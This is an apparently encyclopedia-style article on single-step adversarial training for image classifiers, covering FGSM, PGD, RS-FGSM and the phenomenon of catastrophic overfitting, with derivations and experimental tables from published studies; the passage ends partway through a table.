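# Single-step adversarial training and catastrophic overfitting

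## Adversarial training and the single-step attack

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. At every training step, an attack searches for changes that make the current classifier fail on that step's images, and the classifier then learns from the changed images with their correct labels. Searching with one gradient computation per image roughly doubles the computation needed for training, and searching with ten, a common number, multiplies it by about eleven. Single-step adversarial training uses only one. Researchers long dismissed it as ineffective, but it came back into use in 2020, when the way it fails was named catastrophic overfitting. In catastrophic overfitting, the classifier suddenly loses nearly all robustness to stronger attacks partway through training.

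An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. The change can be invisible. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) altered the output of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, by shifting each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record.

### The threat model and the training objective

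The threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make. Most work on single-step training uses the L-infinity threat model, in which the attacker may change each pixel value independently by at most a radius ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to between 0 and 1, so a radius of 8/255 means eight brightness levels. The allowed set is a small box around the image, with one dimension per pixel value.

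Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label and δ the change to the image. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the allowed change that gives the highest loss for this image and these weights. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no allowed change to that image can fool the network, whichever attack produced it.

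In practice, training alternates between two steps. It holds the weights fixed and searches for a perturbation δ that makes the loss large, then takes a gradient step on the weights at x + δ. Danskin's theorem justifies the second step for smooth losses, because the gradient at an exact maximiser gives a descent direction for the whole objective. Real networks are not smooth and real attacks do not find exact maximisers, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall consistently.

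Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that the inner problem, finding the best adversarial example, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general, and that it must be solved separately for every image. All adversarial training therefore relies on approximate attacks, but researchers disagree about how crude the approximation can be.

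### The fast gradient sign method

The cheapest serious approximation treats the loss as a straight-line function of the input. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image: one number per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Close to x,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Each δ_i may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, and no term in the sum depends on any other. To make the sum as large as possible, make each term as large as possible: move pixel value i up by ε where g_i is positive and down by ε where it is negative. That gives

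$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))$$

and raises the linearised loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. The sizes of the gradients drop out, so a pixel with a weak influence moves as far as a pixel with a strong one.

A classifier for three-pixel images illustrates the attack. Its score is 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 5x₃ − 2.5, and a positive score means "cat". A cat image with pixel values (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) scores 2.4 − 1.5 + 2.0 − 2.5 = 0.4, so the classifier labels it correctly. Under the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), the loss is 0.51 and its gradient with respect to the image is about (−1.6, 1.2, −2.0), with signs (−, +, −). At ε = 0.05, FGSM produces the image (0.55, 0.55, 0.35). The score falls by 0.05 × (4 + 3 + 5) = 0.6 to −0.2, the loss rises to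 0.80, and the classifier no longer labels the image a cat. Of the eight ways to move all three pixels by exactly 0.05, only this one changes the label. The next worst leaves the score at 0.1.

FGSM is exact in this example because the loss depends on the image only through a linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the same kind of model, logistic regression, on handwritten 3s and 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. They also explained why tiny changes to each pixel are enough to cause errors on real images. With n pixel values and weights of average magnitude m, the score can shift by εmn, which grows with n even though each pixel still changes by at most ε. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so its score can shift by 3,072εm.

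Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that, for a deep network, FGSM is guaranteed to find the worst change only if the gradient is constant throughout the box. Goodfellow and colleagues thought networks were close enough to linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption on piecewise-linear networks. It found that an image and its FGSM version usually lie on different linear pieces, and that the network bends more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM still fools undefended networks easily, but it may not find the worst point in the box, and adversarial training depends on finding it.

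### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same move in smaller steps and takes a fresh gradient each time:

1. Start from a random point in the box around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by the step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the edge of the box, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
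5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

PGD-10 takes ten such steps. FGSM takes one, with α = ε, starting from the image itself. Suppose the loss rises over the first 3/255 along the FGSM direction and then falls. FGSM moves the full 8/255, well past the peak, while PGD with steps of 2/255 reverses direction once the slope changes sign.

Mądry and colleagues gave evidence that PGD comes close to solving the inner problem. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture concerns the networks they tried, and isolated points with higher loss could exist. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using seven PGD steps of 2/255 at ε = 8/255. It classified 87.3% of clean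 test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

### What each method costs

The computation needed for training can be measured in passes through the network. For each batch of images, ordinary training uses one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute gradients. Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass, because computing the gradient with respect to the image requires backpropagating through all the layers. Training with K-step PGD therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Training for Free!*).

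| Training method | Forward and backward passes per batch | Weight updates per batch | Passes per weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 of each | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 2 of each | 1 | 2 |
| PGD-10 | 11 of each | 1 | 11 |
| "Free", m replays | m of each | m | 1 |

The last row is Shafahi and colleagues' own method, free adversarial training. A single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the image, and the method uses the image gradient that ordinary training discards. The algorithm adds the current change δ to the batch, runs one forward and one backward pass, updates the weights, and moves δ by a full FGSM step, clipped to the box. It does this m times on the same batch, so that δ builds up over several steps, and then uses δ as the starting point for the next batch. To keep the total computation level, it divides the number of passes over the dataset by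 m. The drawbacks are that each change is computed from the weights as they were before the latest update, and that clean accuracy falls as m grows.

On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues trained a network in 785 minutes with m = 8, compared with 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD-7. Their network had 46.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack, and the PGD-7 network had 45.8%.

Training times measured elsewhere follow the pass counts fairly well. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), FGSM fine-tuning took on average a quarter of the time of PGD-7, which matches the ratio of two passes to eight. In a controlled comparison on CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, measured 1,996 seconds for FGSM training, 1,979 for free training and 6,954 for PGD training. Free training took about as long as FGSM training there, so it adds no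 time over standard training only when the cut in epochs offsets the replays.

These factors determined who could do the research. According to *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), the first group to scale PGD training to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, used 53 machines with one graphics processor each. Shafahi and colleagues did it on four processors in two days. The saving in computation also matters outside image classification. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) used FGSM to train networks that predict how an environment will change, and found that two or three PGD steps took more computation without consistently giving better results.

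### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of test images a model classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists in the box, so robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the model's true robustness, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

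Much of the work on single-step training evaluates models with PGD-50-10, an attack that takes fifty steps from each of ten random starting points. The model fails on an example if any of the ten runs succeeds. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) used this attack with steps of 2/255 at ε = 8/255, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion later used it with steps of ε/4.

Even a long PGD attack can fail. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes this to the fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to zero when a network is extremely confident. The paper introduces AutoAttack, which runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't depend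 on the scale of the network's outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. The network counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of 49 published models, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. It also reversed the ranking of free training and PGD-7 training, which requires more computation. Free training scored a percentage point higher in Shafahi and colleagues' own test, but under AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 models trained with the two methods scored 41.5% (free) and 44.0% (PGD-7).

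The experiments use a handful of image collections:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images in 100 classes, so each class has fewer examples.
- SVHN consists of digits cropped from street-level photographs of house numbers.
- Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels.
- ImageNet has 1,000 classes, more than a million training photographs and 50,000 validation images.

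Older papers also use MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. It is easy, and results on it often don't carry over to harder datasets.

### Single-step training before 2020

Szegedy and colleagues described the earliest attack in 2013. It used a general-purpose optimiser and was too slow to train on. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it, the attack minimises a weighted sum of the squared distance from the original image and the loss for a chosen wrong label, then searches over the weighting for the closest image that the network gives that label. FGSM computes only one gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images. When they tested it with FGSM, the same attack used in training, its error was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for an ordinarily trained network.

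*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied single-step adversarial training to ImageNet. A network trained on FGSM images was more accurate under attack than on clean images, classifying 88.7% of images correctly under FGSM at ε = 8/255 but only 76.6% of clean ones. The paper calls this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, and that change is so simple and predictable that a network can learn to infer the label from it.

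Kurakin and colleagues then switched to a single-step attack that ignores the correct label and pushes the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. Label leaking disappeared, and accuracy under this attack was 74.5% at the same radius. A multi-step version of the attack reduced accuracy to 3.0%, hardly better than the 1.8% of a network with no adversarial training. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reported label leaking even when the attack did not use the correct label, and argued that after single-step training, moving along the attack direction can lower the loss.

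*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained how this could happen. The weights determine both how well the network classifies changed images and which changes the attack finds. Training can therefore reach a low loss either by making the network robust or by making the loss so curved around each image that a single gradient points to a harmless change. The second outcome is a case of gradient masking, in which weak attacks fail because the gradients are misleading, although adversarial examples still exist.

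Their main evidence came from a simple new attack, R+FGSM, which takes a random step of size α and then a gradient step with what remains of the radius:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\mathcal{N}(0,I)), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y))$$

At ε = 16/256, the ordinary single-step attack produced an error rate of 26.6% on Kurakin and colleagues' network. Taking a random step of half the radius before the gradient step raised the error to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raised it only to 58.3%, so near the image, this network's gradient was a worse attack direction than a random one.

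To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues tried training on the randomised attack, R+FGSM, on MNIST. The network reached over 90% accuracy against R+FGSM but only 18.0% against 20-step PGD. They then trained on adversarial examples generated from other, fixed networks instead, because the network being trained cannot weaken those examples. This helped against attacks prepared on a different model, but not against multi-step attacks with full access to the network.

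Mądry and colleagues reached the same conclusion about FGSM by starting from the min-max objective. At large radii, their FGSM-trained networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples the attack produces and had no robustness to PGD. At small radii, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, so they considered FGSM reasonable to train on. This small-radius result got less attention than the failure at large radii. PGD training became the standard, and in 2019 Shafahi and colleagues stated without qualification that training on FGSM, with or without a random step, protects only against single-step attacks.

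The evidence for that conclusion was good but covered only some of the cases the conclusion applied to. It came from large perturbation radii and, for randomised training, from one recipe on MNIST whose random step left only part of the radius for the gradient step. In 2020, Wong and colleagues revisited the question with a different random start and a longer gradient step.

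## Random starting points and the revival of 2020

Wong and colleagues asked why free adversarial training produces networks that resist PGD and plain FGSM training does not, even though both take full FGSM steps. One difference is that free training starts each search from the change left over from the previous batch. That change was computed for other images, so there is little reason to expect it to suit the new ones. Wong and colleagues therefore suspected that almost any start away from the clean image would work, and they tried random noise. The resulting method is FGSM with a random start (RS-FGSM).

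### How RS-FGSM works

For every batch, RS-FGSM runs PGD for a single long step. It draws a random change η, with each pixel's value uniform between −ε and ε, and computes the gradient at the noisy image x + η, not at the clean one. It then steps by α along the gradient's sign and clips the total change to the box:

$$\delta_{\text{RS}} = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big[\eta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, y))\big]$$

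where Π stands for the clipping. The cost per batch is the same as for plain FGSM.

The recommended step size is α = 1.25ε, which is 10/255 at ε = 8/255. If a pixel's gradient is positive, the step raises the pixel by 10 brightness levels. A pixel that the noise shifted to −5 ends at +5, within the allowed range of ±8. One that the noise shifted to +3 reaches +13 and is clipped back to +8. Every pixel that starts above −2 ends at +8, which accounts for 62.5% of the possible starts. The other 37.5% end up spread evenly between +2 and +8.

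The earlier R+FGSM of Tramèr and colleagues typically moves every pixel by exactly half the radius, up or down, and then by half the radius again, so each pixel ends either back at its original value or at the edge of the box. Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 with both kinds of noise and both step sizes, using ten random seeds for each combination:

| Noise | Gradient step | Robust accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
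|---|---|---|
| Half-radius signs (R+FGSM) | Half the radius | 34.6 ± 36.1% |
| Half-radius signs | Full radius | 26.5 ± 32.5% |
| Uniform over the box | Half the radius | 72.9 ± 10.4% |
| Uniform over the box | Full radius | 86.2 ± 0.8% |

The uniform noise accounted for most of the difference, and the longer step helped only when combined with it. R+FGSM's results varied so much between runs that some networks must have become fairly robust while others had almost no robustness. A single network, like the one Tramèr and colleagues reported, was therefore a poor measure of the method.

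### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiment trained PreAct ResNet-18, a medium-sized convolutional network, at ε = 8/255 and tested it with PGD-50-10. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Starting point | Step size | Early stopping | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | No | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Clean image | 8/255 | Yes | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Previous batch's change | 8/255 | No | 86.02% | 42.37% |
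| Random | 8/255 | No | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | No | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | No | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Random | 16/255 | Yes | 70.93% | 40.38% |

Using random noise as the starting point, with nothing else changed, raised robust accuracy from zero to 44.01%. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation worked nearly as well, as Wong and colleagues had suspected. The failure did not show in clean accuracy, which was 85.18% for the network with no robustness and 85.32% for the one trained with random starting points.

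The step size mattered as much as the starting point. In a sweep of step sizes from 1/255 to 16/255, robustness increased with step size up to 10/255, but networks trained with steps larger than 11/255 had no robustness.

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting and proposed a way to detect it that took little compute. At the end of each epoch (one pass over the training images), they ran a five-step PGD attack on a single training batch and stopped training if robust accuracy had suddenly dropped. Early stopping preserved around 40% robust accuracy in the failing configurations, but it lowered clean accuracy by about 15 points because training ended before the network had finished learning.

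Much of this result had appeared two years earlier. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 with a single full-radius step at ε = 8/255. Without a random start, the network classified 99.1% of images correctly under FGSM and none under seven-step PGD. With a uniform random start, it reached 48.0% under seven-step PGD and 42.9% under twenty-step PGD. Mądry and colleagues' multi-step network had scored 50.0% and 45.8%. Wang and Zhang used the comparison as a diagnostic while developing a different method, which also altered the training labels. They noted that one-step training still failed at radii of 12/255 and 16/255. Wong and colleagues cite the paper, but for its finding that fewer, larger PGD steps can work as well as many small ones.

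### Where the speed came from

Wong and colleagues reported training a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, compared with about 80 hours for Mądry and colleagues' PGD training. Most of the speedup comes from two techniques popular in DAWNBench, a competition for fast training, rather than from the attack. A cyclic learning rate raises the size of the weight updates steadily from zero to a high maximum and then lowers it back to zero, which lets a network converge in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. Mixed-precision arithmetic does much of the computation with 16-bit numbers, which recent graphics processors handle faster.

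Both techniques work with any form of adversarial training. Wong and colleagues applied them to all three methods and measured the time each needed to reach 45%:

| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free training, original code | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD-7, accelerated | 10 | 105 | 17.49 |
| Free training, accelerated | 80 | 13 | 17.44 |
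| RS-FGSM, accelerated | 15 | 25 | 6.34 |

Accelerated PGD-7 trained 284 times faster than the original PGD-7 code, partly because it used a different network. RS-FGSM was 2.8 times faster still. An RS-FGSM epoch takes about a quarter as long as a PGD-7 epoch, as expected from the pass counts, but RS-FGSM needed 15 epochs to reach the target and PGD-7 needed only ten. Free training gained least from the cyclic schedule and lost its advantage over PGD.

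The paper's claim that RS-FGSM is "as effective as PGD-based training" holds against the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published, but that figure came from a different network under a weaker attack. When Wong and colleagues trained their own network with accelerated PGD-7 for 40 epochs in the same experiments, it reached 50.69%, 4.6 points above their best RS-FGSM result. That run took 68.8 minutes, compared with 12.2 for the RS-FGSM run.

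Other groups found a gap of about the same size. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) measured 51.74% for PGD training with a conventional learning-rate schedule and early stopping, against 46.14% for RS-FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 50.04% with PGD-10 and 45.10% with RS-FGSM. At this radius, RS-FGSM thus loses roughly five points of robustness but trains several times faster.

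### Verification on MNIST and the ImageNet result

Earlier single-step networks had looked robust only because weak attacks failed on them, so Wong and colleagues wanted evidence that did not depend on an attack. They trained two small MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, one with RS-FGSM and one with 40-step PGD, and checked them with mixed-integer linear programming. This method encodes the network as linear constraints, with some binary variables, and a solver then either finds a change of at most ε per pixel that alters the label or proves that none exists.

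At ε = 0.1, the solver proved the RS-FGSM network robust on 96.8% of test images and the PGD-trained network on 96.7%. Their accuracies under the PGD attack at the same radius were 97.53% and 97.66%, so the attack had overstated their robustness by only about a point. This rules out gradient masking as the source of the RS-FGSM network's robustness at that radius. However, the networks were trained at ε = 0.3, where the problem was too large to solve. The only results at that radius come from the attack, under which accuracy was 88.77% for RS-FGSM and 89.90% for PGD. Exact verification was also infeasible for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks.

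On ImageNet, training a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, with RS-FGSM took 12 hours on four graphics processors. Free training had taken 52 hours on the same machine.

| Radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | RS-FGSM | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.14 |
| 2/255 | Free | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.20 |
| 4/255 | RS-FGSM | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.14 |
| 4/255 | Free | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.20 |

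The robust accuracies are close, but RS-FGSM lost between three and five points of clean accuracy. Much of the time saving again came from the schedule, which ran for 15 epochs and used smaller images in the early ones. Mixed precision contributed less, cutting the RS-FGSM run from 14.59 hours to 12.14. When Wong and colleagues put free training on the same short schedule, with the same amount of computation as RS-FGSM, its robust accuracy at 4/255 was at most 27.81%. They had not tuned the schedule for free training, and they cautioned against reading the result as a fair ranking.

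The ImageNet result also does not depend on the random start, which matters only at radii where plain FGSM fails. Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the training with plain FGSM and saw no collapse at either radius. Plain FGSM did slightly better than RS-FGSM, with 42.1% against 41.1% at 2/255 and 30.6% against 27.8% at 4/255. This fits Mądry and colleagues' earlier observation that FGSM is adequate at small radii.

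### Does training need examples from the whole box?

Wong and colleagues attributed the benefit of a random start to the wider range of perturbations it produces. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε, so all its examples lie at the corners of the box of allowed perturbations, and the network could learn to resist only those. With a random start, some pixels move by less than ε, so training also includes examples away from the corners. They wrote that adversarial examples "need to span the entire threat model".

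Two observations supported this. Training failed with a step of 16/255, which is long enough to carry a pixel from one edge of the box to the other and so pushes every example into a corner regardless of the noise. When Wong and colleagues attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the successful changes tended to lie between the original pixel values and the edges, where the network had seen no examples. On a robust network, the successful changes lay closer to the edges.

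Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the explanation by removing variety from PGD-10 training, a method that works. Before each weight update, they set the perturbation of every pixel in the finished example to +ε or −ε, so the network trained only on corners of the box. If training needs the interior, this network should have failed as FGSM networks do. It reached 50.64 ± 0.23% robust accuracy over five seeds, compared with 50.48 ± 0.20% for ordinary PGD-10 training. Plain FGSM, which also trained only on corners, ended at 0.00%.

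Examples at the corners are therefore enough, provided the attack finds the right corners. PGD uses ten gradients to find them, and FGSM uses one. Variety might still help an attack that finds the wrong corners, but the experiment removes the main reason for thinking that the random start helps by adding variety.

### The length of the perturbation

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed instead that the random start works by shortening the perturbation. All the attacks here limit each pixel's change to ε, but their perturbations can differ in Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With d pixel values, an FGSM perturbation always has length ε√d, because every pixel moves by the full ε. RS-FGSM moves some pixels by less than ε, so its perturbation is shorter.

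The expected length follows from the perturbation of one pixel. Suppose the pixel's gradient is positive (the negative case is symmetrical), and let α be between 0 and 2ε. The noise η is uniform between −ε and ε, and the final perturbation is the smaller of η + α and ε.

- With probability α/2ε the pixel reaches the edge, and its squared change is ε². This contributes αε/2 to the average.
- Otherwise it ends somewhere between α − ε and ε, with every position equally likely. Integrating the squared change over that range contributes (ε³ − (α − ε)³)/6ε.

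Adding the two parts and multiplying by the number of pixel values gives the expected squared length. Its square root is an upper bound on the expected length, and a very tight one for images with thousands of pixel values:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta_{\text{RS}}\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

At the recommended α = 1.25ε, the three terms under the second root are −0.326ε², 0.781ε² and 0.333ε², which add up to 0.789ε², so the root is 0.89ε. At ε = 8/255, RS-FGSM perturbations are thus about as long as if every pixel had moved by 7.1/255. The figure is 6.5/255 with α = ε. With α = 2ε, a step of 16/255, it is 8/255, the same as for plain FGSM, which is consistent with the failure of that step size.

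Shorter perturbations help because FGSM relies on a straight-line approximation of the loss. For a smooth function, the approximation error grows with the square of the distance. Networks built from rectified linear units are not smooth, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion checked the effect directly. They took perturbations that changed every pixel by the maximum allowed amount and set some of the changes to zero, which shortens a perturbation without reducing its largest pixel change. The error depended strongly on length in both ordinary and robust networks, and was larger along FGSM directions than along random ones.

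If length is what matters, plain FGSM with a slightly shorter step should do as well as RS-FGSM, with no randomness at all. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained three sets of networks for ε = 8/255, with early stopping and five seeds each:

| Training attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 8/255 | 36.35 ± 1.74% |
| Plain FGSM | 7/255 | 45.35 ± 0.48% |
| RS-FGSM | 10/255 | 45.60 ± 0.19% |

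Shortening the step by one brightness level recovered nearly all the benefit of the random start. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) similarly found that plain FGSM with a step of 4/255 does not collapse. However, a shorter step keeps the attack from reaching the outer part of the box, so the network trains against weaker attacks than it will face.

The experiment is good evidence that randomness is not essential, but weaker evidence that perturbation length alone explains the results. Early stopping scores each run at its best point, so the matching scores do not show that the two methods are equally safe from later collapse. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) raised a more direct objection. In RS-FGSM, the noise both shifts the point at which the algorithm computes the gradient and forms part of the final perturbation,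 and the paper found that training failed when either was missing.

The length account predicts the failure without noise in the final perturbation, because a step of 1.25ε then moves every pixel to the edge or beyond. It does not predict the failure when the algorithm computes the gradient at the clean image but keeps the noise in the perturbation. The expected length is unchanged in that case, since the formula above holds whichever way the gradients point, so where the algorithm computes the gradient must matter too. Tramèr and colleagues originally proposed a random step for this reason, to escape the sharply curved region around the image. Length alone also doesn't explain the results of N-FGSM (2022), which *SORA* (2026) describes as using larger noise and no clipping. Its perturbations are longer, yet training still avoids catastrophic overfitting.

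### Recovery from brief collapses

Li and colleagues offered a different explanation after measuring robustness every ten batches, instead of the usual once per epoch, over the last five epochs of RS-FGSM runs on CIFAR-10. One run had looked stable throughout, but its robust accuracy had suddenly dropped and then recovered within a few batches. In another run, robust accuracy dropped just as suddenly and never recovered.

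On this account, the random start helps the network recover from the collapse more than it prevents it. Once the gradient at the clean image has become misleading, plain FGSM keeps producing examples that don't fool the network. A gradient computed at a random nearby point may still produce one that does, and training on a few batches of such examples is enough to restore robustness.

To test this, Li and colleagues trained with plain FGSM, without the random start, and switched to PGD for a few batches to help the network recover whenever robust accuracy on held-out images fell sharply. The network collapsed and recovered several times and stayed robust overall. Adding the random start back made the collapses much rarer, so noise seems to reduce how often they happen as well as helping the network recover. The reduction in collapses is compatible with the length account, and the help with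 recovery gives a reason why the location of the gradient should matter.

Random recovery is unreliable, and Li and colleagues expected it to fail in a long enough run. They trained 25 networks with RS-FGSM and different seeds, planning 100 epochs and replacing the cyclic learning-rate schedule with a conventional one. Every network collapsed permanently before epoch 70. The 30-epoch schedule that made RS-FGSM fast had also protected it from collapse by ending training early.

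### How far the random start reaches

Problems with RS-FGSM appeared almost at once. In February 2020, *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* reported that networks trained with it often learned to obscure their gradients and had no robustness against attacks that do not use gradients.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested RS-FGSM at different perturbation radii. On SVHN, it had 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255, although it worked at that radius on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet at 6/255, it collapsed after about three epochs and finished at 0.1% robust accuracy, while plain FGSM kept 20.6%. RS-FGSM's shorter perturbations should have produced the opposite result, but ImageNet training required too much computation for them to repeat the run with other seeds.

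On CIFAR-10 with the 30-epoch schedule, plain FGSM worked up to a radius of 6/255. RS-FGSM worked up to 9/255, but its robust accuracy fell to 0% at 10/255. Early stopping recovered part of the robustness at larger radii, but at 16/255 RS-FGSM still reached only 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10. By the length formula, RS-FGSM perturbations at the 9/255 limit are as long as perturbations that move every pixel by 8.0/255. Plain FGSM collapses with steps of that size, so the random start helps somewhat more than the reduction in length can explain.

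## How robustness collapses during training

Plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 works at first. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch run, the network reached 40.1% accuracy under PGD and 43.5% under FGSM, the attack used in training. Around epoch 23, within a single epoch, PGD accuracy fell to 0.0% and FGSM accuracy jumped to 86.7%. Until then FGSM had been a good substitute for PGD, with the average PGD loss never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss. Afterwards the two attacks changed images in almost unrelated directions.

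*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* defines catastrophic overfitting for any pair of attacks as a sudden rise in accuracy under the weaker attack, which is used in training, together with a sudden fall in accuracy under the stronger one. Both changes occur on training and test images alike, so the network has overfitted to the attack rather than to the training images.

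Counting collapses across many training logs requires exact thresholds. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) counts a collapse when PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 30 percentage points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy stays above 30%. This excludes the brief collapses that Li and colleagues saw, in which robustness recovered within a few batches.

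### Why the training log looks normal

A single-step training run computes its loss on the FGSM examples it generates. When the network collapses, that loss falls and FGSM accuracy roughly doubles, so training appears to be improving.

Clean accuracy does not reveal a collapse either, as Wong and colleagues' runs showed. On SVHN at 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's collapsed RS-FGSM networks reached 95.38% clean accuracy, close to the 96.00% of a network with no adversarial training. These figures are consistent with Pan's argument that after a collapse the training attack has no effect, so the network is in practice training on clean images.

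*Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that clean accuracy on the training images drops at the moment of collapse, whereas Pan saw clean accuracy rise from 73% to 80%. The two measurements may not be comparable, because Pan first recomputed the statistics used by the network's normalisation layers, which can change measured accuracy a great deal.

### The collapse batch by batch

The collapse happens too fast to track by epoch. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* restarted a plain FGSM run one epoch before its collapse and followed it by batch, with 196 batches of 256 images in each epoch. The network stayed robust for the first 140 batches. Between batches 140 and 392, PGD-10 accuracy dropped to zero, and the smallest perturbation that could change the predicted label shrank. Over the same batches, FGSM perturbations at 20%, 60% and 100% of their full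 length did about equally little damage. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image grew quickly only after batch 392, when robustness was already gone. Large input gradients therefore look more like a consequence of the collapse than its trigger.

Pan made a finer record. He trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using batches of 128 images and a 100-epoch schedule, and it collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with each of three seeds. Measured once per epoch, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% in one step. Checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the fall took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. Two checkpoints 100 batches apart, one on each side of the fall, compare as follows:

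| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD-10 directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

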